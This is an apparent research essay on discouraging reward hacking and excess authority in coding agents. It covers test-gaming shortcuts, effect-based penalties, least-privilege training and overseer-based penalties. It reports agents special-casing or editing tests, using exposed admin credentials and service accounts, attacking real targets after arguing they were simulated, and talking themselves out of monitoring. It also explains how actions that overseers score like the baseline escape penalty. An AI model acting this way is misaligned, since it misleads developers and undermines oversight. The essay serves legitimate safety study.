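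Other agents fail one step earlier, when they apply the concept. Khursheed and colleagues mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets because it argued that they were simulated. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in an October 2026 report that agents doing ordinary engineering work had read routine instructions as permission to drop a safeguard.

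### A test that contradicts the task

A ban on cheating depends on what counts as cheating, and some shortcuts in the bug-fix example are hard to classify. Suppose the library's documentation says a function rounds 2.5 up to 3, but one test expects 2. The agent can add a line that returns 2 for that single input. A programmer might write the same line if the test recorded a deliberate exception for an important customer, but would probably call it cheating if the test was wrong.

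Explicit instructions can settle whether an action counts as cheating. Khursheed and colleagues gave models impossible tasks, with a prompt telling them to stop if they found a flawed test and not to shape their code around it. A model that passed such a test had broken an explicit instruction, so a vague concept of cheating can't explain those hacks. Without the instruction, an honest agent could still write code that special-cases the test and tell the user about it. Similarly, under their rule on evaluations, a model that can't genuinely complete a task should say so.

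An automated grader that only runs the tests gives 0 to an agent that stops and reports the contradiction to the user, and 1 to an agent that special-cases the test. In the redistribution formula, shortcut B then overtakes honest work at 6.9 instead of 10.6, because honest work earns nothing. Contradictions also arise by accident. Khursheed and colleagues had to leave out 120 of the 696 impossible repository tasks because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files. An agent therefore can't assume that someone meant a failing test to fail, or that the user wants it to pass.

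### A credential that anyone can read

Reading the configuration file is ordinary debugging, and nothing in the container prevents the agent from using the admin credential it finds there. Whether that use is unauthorized depends on what the owner intended, and the container may hold no record of that. Someone may have left the credential there by mistake, or put it there so that the agent could change the test runner's settings.

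People usually assume that having access doesn't mean having permission. A key under a doormat doesn't entitle a visitor to enter the house, and most written discussion of computer security treats a leaked password the same way. A language model has probably learned this default, but an agent can easily argue its way around it by reasoning that the developer put the file in its workspace and asked it to make the tests pass. Rewarded models produced this kind of argument when their rules got in the way.

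"Unauthorized access" doesn't cover the service account if the agent has permission to use it. A developer who wants to forbid its use needs a different category, such as excess authority, and the model then has to judge what the task requires. The Hugging Face incident included a clearer violation of the default. The agents used working credentials they found exposed on the internet, although METR's evidence suggests that they knew the attack was wrong. The concept can fail because the agent doesn't know whose access a credential provides, or because it uses the credential despite knowing that this is wrong.

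### A fix that someone has already published

Copying the maintainers' fix may not be wrong. A user with a broken library would be glad to hear that a newer release solves the problem, and an agent that refused to look for one would be a poor programmer. In a training environment meant to teach the agent to find bugs, the same search defeats the purpose of the task. Whether copying the fix is cheating depends on what the task is for, even though the command that downloads it is the same in both cases.

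An instruction not to cheat therefore leaves the agent to guess which situation it is in. If the developer trains it to treat every search as cheating, it may stop looking up solutions even when users want it to. The developer can more specifically forbid using any existing copy of the solution. This rule still covers a whole category, including caches, installed packages and the project's website, without naming them. But the rule leaves open whether the agent may read a discussion that explains the fix without giving the code.

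The wording matters most when the developer can't detect every copied fix. Each undetected copy earns full reward, and if the agent regards copying as forbidden, the reward also teaches it that breaking a rule can earn reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result suggests that explicit permission to look things up might then do less damage than a ban that the agent is rewarded for breaking. With permission, the agent would still learn to copy instead of finding bugs, so the developer would have to choose between a less capable agent and one that may care less about rules.

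## Penalizing what was gained instead of which action was taken

Under a ban on cheating or unauthorized access, the agent or a judge has to decide whether a particular act counts. An effect-based penalty instead depends on what changed or what the agent gained, regardless of which action caused it. In the bug-fix example, a penalty on using admin rights covers both the admin credential and the service account, even if the developer knows only about the credential. Effect-based penalties predate language-model agents and come from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal.

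### Reachability and attainable utility

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. If $N$ is the number of steps a policy takes to get from state $\tilde s$ to state $s$, the reachability of $s$ is

$$R(\tilde s; s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never get back to has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if it had done nothing, and penalizes the loss. Moving a vase costs little because the agent can move it back, while breaking it costs a lot. But this penalty doesn't discourage power-seeking, because a new credential makes more states reachable,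 not fewer.

Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), counts gains as well as losses. The designer supplies several auxiliary goals alongside the real one. For each auxiliary goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing:

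$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{no-op})\,\big|$$

The agent then optimizes its ordinary reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty, divided by a scale such as the sum of the no-op values.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that preserving so many abilities matters because designers may have to correct the reward function later, and the correction won't help if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. An agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious agents that still did their tasks, probably because destroying something or opening a new area changes how well the agent could achieve many different goals.

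### Access that is one command away

The bug-fix container shows how the penalty treats different kinds of change. Suppose a goal is worth $0.9^n$ if the agent needs $n$ more steps to reach it after its next action. The three auxiliary goals are reading another user's files, installing a package system-wide, and retrieving last year's version of the library from version history. The first two require logging in to the service account.

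| Next action | Read another user's files | Install a system package | Retrieve last year's version | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fix a line of the library | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Log in to the service account | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Delete the version history | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 |

The penalty for deleting the history is five times the penalty for logging in. Logging in barely changes the agent's prospects because an agent that does nothing now can still log in at the next step. Divided by the scale of 2.52, the penalty for logging in is only about 0.07. If using the service account gives a reward of 0.95 and honest work gives 0.35, honest work scores higher only if $\lambda$ exceeds 8.4. The penalty would be ten times larger if this were the agent's only chance to log in, for example because a temporary password was about to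 expire.

Attainable utility measures what the agent could do, so it counts access within easy reach as access the agent already has. That is a reasonable view of power, and it implies that whoever left the account open is responsible. But the developer wants to penalize using the account, so the penalty has to compare the access the agent used with the access the task required.

### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

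Nobody can compute the best attainable reward for every auxiliary goal in a real container. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple checks or anything else that produces a number. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score $U(s,a)$ for how much it prefers it. The candidates always include a conservative baseline $a_0$, such as deferring to a human. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

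$$U(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. An action becomes expensive when several of them score it very differently from the baseline.

The system also adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. After each action it observes a loss $\ell$, which is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a harmless one, and updates

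$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each harmful outcome raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm converges to $\alpha$ or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the agent fall back on a safe baseline. They also tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real repository bug fixes, using weaker overseers to constrain a stronger agent with adversarial aims. The measured violation rates closely matched the targets.

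The guarantee covers only observed harm. An unnoticed violation counts as harmless and lowers $\lambda$. An action that every overseer scores the same as the baseline carries no penalty, however large $\lambda$ is. The method only chooses among actions at deployment and never updates the policy. If a developer put the same penalty in a training reward, the updates would favor harmful actions that overseers can't distinguish from the baseline, much as training against a detector favors hacks it misses.

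### Measuring authority against the needs of the task

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Alexander Tu and Michael Tu apply an effect-based penalty during reinforcement learning. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside services.) They argue that permission gates, which block risky-looking actions before they run, have the same weakness as a list of penalized behaviors, because an agent can often make the same change through a file edit or another route the gate doesn't check. They cite an outside stress test of the gate in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the gate's scope.

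Tu and Tu give every action a score from 0 to 1 on each of six dimensions:

- write: how much it changes files or other state
- execution: whether it runs code
- external: whether it reaches beyond the environment
- secret: whether it touches sensitive data
- scope: how broad its effects are
- persistence: whether it leaves changes that outlast the task

A program called a broker scores each action twice and keeps the higher score on each dimension. Before execution, it examines the command, its options and the paths it names. Afterward, it examines what changed in the files, which processes ran and which sensitive locations they opened. The first audit ensures that blocked attempts still count. Without it, an agent could try every account without being penalized for blocked attempts, and training updates would reinforce the habit whenever an attempt worked. The second audit catches effects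 that aren't apparent from the command's text, such as a script with a harmless name that reads passwords.

The score for the whole rollout, $z_\tau$, is the highest value reached on each dimension. Each task also has a sufficient envelope $z_{\text{req}}$, the authority that is enough to complete it. The excess authority is then

$$\Delta = \max(z_\tau - z_{\text{req}},\, 0)$$

calculated separately for each dimension. If the task is only to read a bug report and suggest a fix, any write is excess. A task that copies information from an outside service into a database has an envelope that includes both external access and writing, so the same write costs nothing.

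### Scoring the bug-fix routes

Suppose the envelope for the bug-fix task allows moderate writing and running code, but no external access, no secrets and only narrow, temporary effects. The table uses invented scores for each route and subtracts the total excess over the envelope from the average reward. The pass rates come from the earlier example, except for the two ways of recovering the published fix, which are each given a pass rate of 0.94.

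| Route | Excess authority | Reward under the two-entry list | Reward under the authority penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test files | none | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| Use the admin credential | secret 0.7, scope 0.6, persistence 0.4 | −0.03 | −0.73 |
| Change what the tests import | none | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Use the service account | scope 0.6, persistence 0.4 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Download the published fix | external 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
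| Copy the fix from a local cache | none | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fix the bug honestly | none | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The authority penalty removes the incentive to use the service account, even though nobody listed it, and would do the same for any other account with those rights. But unlike the list, it doesn't discourage editing the tests, because changing a test file takes no more authority than changing a source file. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option would go back to editing the tests.

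Closing this gap requires a check on where the agent writes. Tu and Tu's verifiers, for example, reject any write that the task doesn't call for. With a similar check, editing the tests and changing what they import would both fail, leaving the cached fix as the best shortcut. The developer could remove that shortcut only by deleting the cached copy. If honest work needs the network for documentation, the envelope must also allow external access, and the downloaded fix earns 0.94 again.

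### What the reward pays for

The full reward in Tu and Tu's experiment has eight terms:

$$R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H - \big[\,0.75B + 0.20P + 0.12F_r + 0.05\,(U + F_u)\,\big]$$

$S$ is task success and $E$ is the evidence the agent gathered for its answer. $P$ penalizes excess authority, with more weight on secrets. $U$ covers unnecessary and repeated actions, $H$ rewards handing a task to a human when that is the right decision, and $B$ is the severity of blocked actions. $F_u$ marks malformed actions and $F_r$ marks reads of forbidden data. Because $F_r$ penalizes a listed behavior, the reward combines a list with the broader measure of excess authority, $P$.

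The penalty for excess authority is smaller than the reward for success. Suppose that $P$ is 1 for the service account, that nothing blocks it, and that the agent always gathers enough evidence. Using the account then earns $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.57$ on average, while honest work earns $0.35 \times 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.41$. The honest success rate would have to exceed about 62% for honest work to earn more. The penalty for a blocked attempt with a severity of 1 is 0.75, which is more than the reward for success. Much of the deterrence in this design therefore depends on the broker blocking the most serious actions. A developer whose tasks are as hard as the bug-fix example would need a larger weight on $P$.

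### Results from a single trained model

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,500 synthetic tasks with eight rollouts each. An attempt counts as a safe success if the agent completes the task with enough evidence, leaves everything in the right state and doesn't exceed its authority in any reportable way. Over 2,896 attempts at 500 held-out tasks, the safe success rate rose from 64.4% to 98.5%.

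Most of that gain, about 30 of the 34 points, came from a greater ability to complete tasks. The overall success rate rose from about 69%, including the 4.6% of attempts the untrained model completed with excess authority, to 99% after training. Training also clearly reduced the share of successful attempts with excess authority, from 6.6% to 0.8%.

On the 200 held-out tasks from families absent from training, the trained model succeeded safely in all 1,020 attempts, compared with 689 for the untrained model. The trained model never tried to get the planted secrets, while the untrained model tried 79 times. The held-out tasks had new content but used the same broker, sandbox and checking conventions as the training tasks.

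Training helped less in unfamiliar settings. On ToolPrivBench, where every task is solvable with ordinary tools, the trained model used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in 45.0% of scenarios and the untrained model in 45.2%. Telling the models to prefer low privileges lowered these rates to 37.9% and 41.2% respectively, so training seems to have made the model somewhat more responsive to such an instruction. On *FORTIS*, training reduced the rate of over-privileged choices only from 43.3% to 40.7% on the items both models answered in a readable form.

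Tu and Tu then trained for 400 more steps, with half the tasks modeled on ToolPrivBench and half repeated from the original set. Unnecessary use of high-privilege tools fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with the instruction. The reward formula and the audits stayed the same, so the difference came from the tasks. A penalty that covers every route in its own environment doesn't necessarily produce restraint in a different one. Tu and Tu chose this extra training after seeing the first ToolPrivBench results, so it is weaker evidence of general transfer than a test fixed in advance.

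These figures all come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller evaluation set, the three runs reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% safe success. Tu and Tu attribute instability in the weaker runs to malformed tool calls. They set the reward weights by hand and ran no version without the six-part measure, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that measure and how much from the terms for blocked actions and forbidden reads.

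### Penalizing harm to absent teams

A penalty can also depend on harm to other people. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two agents in a simulated company's code repository, each with its own files and its own task. One agent needs a change to a file the other owns. The rules require such changes to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable. The owner often makes the change anyway, which the experimenters call a favor. The owner has permission to edit the file and gets no reward for making the change.

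On the tasks designed as traps, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, but a safe alternative always exists. By default, the agents did favors on 77.5% of these tasks, and 43.9% of the favors caused harm. The experimenters then deducted 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, the same number the agents earned for passing one of their own tests. With this penalty, the agents did favors on 70.5% of the tasks, and 24.1% of the favors caused harm, so harmful favors fell from about 34% of tasks to about 17%.

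In many cases, the penalty changed how the agents helped. In one task, the owner had raised a shared limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service. Under the penalty, the owner instead added a separate setting for the service that needed the larger limit. The penalty also stopped some harmless help. In another task, an owner that had previously made a safe change only endorsed the proposal and left the file unchanged.

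The penalty was a scoring rule described in the prompt, and the experimenters didn't train the model on it. They tested it only on GPT-6 Luna, with 20 series of 10 tasks. Reports that identified which change had broken the other teams' tests worked slightly better than the penalty, with harm in 20.7% of favors and a favor rate of 87.0%. Some of the harm therefore seems to have come from agents not knowing what their changes did, which a penalty can fix only if the agent learns what it was penalized for.

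### Steering agents away from power in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text-based games, measures power more directly. Its annotations record how each choice affects four sources of power, namely physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took ten of these games and trained an agent for each one to score as many points as possible. During play, they mixed the agent's action probabilities with those of classifiers that predicted whether a choice involved power-seeking or some ethical violation:

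$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The results below put the power of an agent that chooses at random at 100.

| Agent | Power | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points only | 163.7 | 29.7 |
| Classifiers mixed in during play ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 96.4 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on predicted harm during training | 106.3 | 27.7 |

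Mixing in the classifiers removed the extra power but also about 80% of the agent's lead in points over random play. During training, the older method in the last row lowered the estimated value of actions that a classifier flagged as harmful. It achieved about 85% of that reduction in power and kept almost 90% of the lead. It may have kept more of the lead because an agent trained under a penalty can learn other ways to score, while an agent steered after training has never practiced them. The comparison is rough because the power figure for the mixed agents is an average over agents that each avoided a single attribute.

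Agents steered away from killing, physical harm or power also tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest this is because the alternative to a severe violation in the games is often a milder one. Swapping violence for lying may be an improvement, but an agent judged only on its power score would simply appear better behaved.

### What the measurement can miss

Every effect-based penalty needs a baseline to compare outcomes with. If the baseline is doing nothing, even a requested bug fix counts as a deviation, and the penalty discourages the agent from repairing a failing server. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make while it works. An envelope avoids both problems because it describes what the task needs, but someone has to write it. Tu and Tu's synthetic tasks came with reviewed envelopes, whereas an ordinary user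 just types a request. A language model could try to write the envelope, but Tu and Tu cite a benchmark, AuthBench, in which frontier models withheld access that tasks required and granted access that tasks didn't require.

An agent that reads a password gains something without changing the state. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office where each tool declares its effect as pure calculation, reading, writing or an irreversible ("destructive") change. A program can then check a rollout without a judge, for example by confirming that the user approved every irreversible change. The paper classifies sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. By the same reasoning, reading a secret is irreversible, but the paper's check treats reading as harmless. Tu and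 Tu's separate dimension for secrets addresses this, as long as the broker knows which files are sensitive.

Declaring a tool's effects doesn't ensure that a model will learn to act on them. Kovalenko and Redchych's models learned to ask before taking irreversible actions, but those that never saw the declarations tied the habit to tool names and lost much of it on unfamiliar tools. Adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

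The penalty misses gains on any dimension that isn't scored. In the bug-fix example, copying the cached fix gains information that the six scores don't count. Deception was a similar gap in the text games. Taking the highest score across a rollout creates another gap, because an agent that reads 10,000 customer records one at a time gets the same low scope score as an agent that reads one. Adding up the scores would fix this but would penalize long, honest rollouts. These gaps are still easier to manage than a list of commands, because one added dimension covers every route to that kind of gain.

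Some tasks also need privileged access. An agent that publishes a software release may have to use a secret key, so its envelope must allow access to secrets. But the envelope records how much authority the agent may use, not which key, so a rollout can substitute a different, equally sensitive key and stay inside it. A more precise envelope would name the key. That again requires writing a list, but a list of what one task needs is much shorter than a list of everything it doesn't.

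### Approved options instead of bans

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that he prefers approved strategies to a blacklist, which supports using this kind of short list. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains how an agent might learn what people have approved without having to copy it exactly.

Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits numbers unlike any of the examples, such as −1 or an enormous odd number. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and admits far fewer. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that admits as little as possible. Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that has to make a safe burrito. If it learns from a burrito poisoned with botulinum that botulinum is bad, it may still use ricin. If it stays close to burritos that were fine to eat, it avoids both without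 anyone naming a poison.

For the bug-fix agent, the approved examples could be rollouts that read the code, edit the library's source and run the tests. None of them logs in to another account or changes what the tests import, so a conservative rule excludes both actions. The cached fix is harder to exclude because honest rollouts also read installed packages. An authority envelope works the same way, but it approves amounts of access instead of kinds of action.

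Choudhury and colleagues compared banning an action with limiting agents to an approved scope, in a version of their experiment where agents did favors on 86% of tasks. The ban told agents to ask only the reviewer for changes, not each other. Agents stopped asking each other, but favors still occurred on 61% of tasks because owners saw the requests to the reviewer in a shared channel and volunteered. The share of harmful favors hardly changed. When a rule instead told agents to make only the changes their own task needed, favors fell to zero.

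This approved scope also blocked legitimate work, since agents that needed a change failed their tasks without the reviewer. When Choudhury and colleagues kept the reviewer available throughout a smaller run, without either rule, favors also disappeared and 93% of those tasks succeeded. A narrow scope therefore blocks much less legitimate work when the approved route works.

Yudkowsky proposed conservatism as a backstop for impact measures. If a measure has a loophole and the AI plans to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars, a step such as taking stars apart for material would be so unlike any approved action that the AI wouldn't take it automatically. He also accepted that a powerful enough search could find loopholes in a conservative rule. A command line makes such loopholes likely, because one approved program, such as Python, can carry out almost any other action.

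An agent could also flag unusual steps for a person to approve, instead of avoiding them. In the example, it might ask before using the service account, which would show the developer a route that wasn't on the list. But people tend to approve what an agent asks for. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Tu and Tu. Flagging therefore works best when flags are rare enough for someone to read them.
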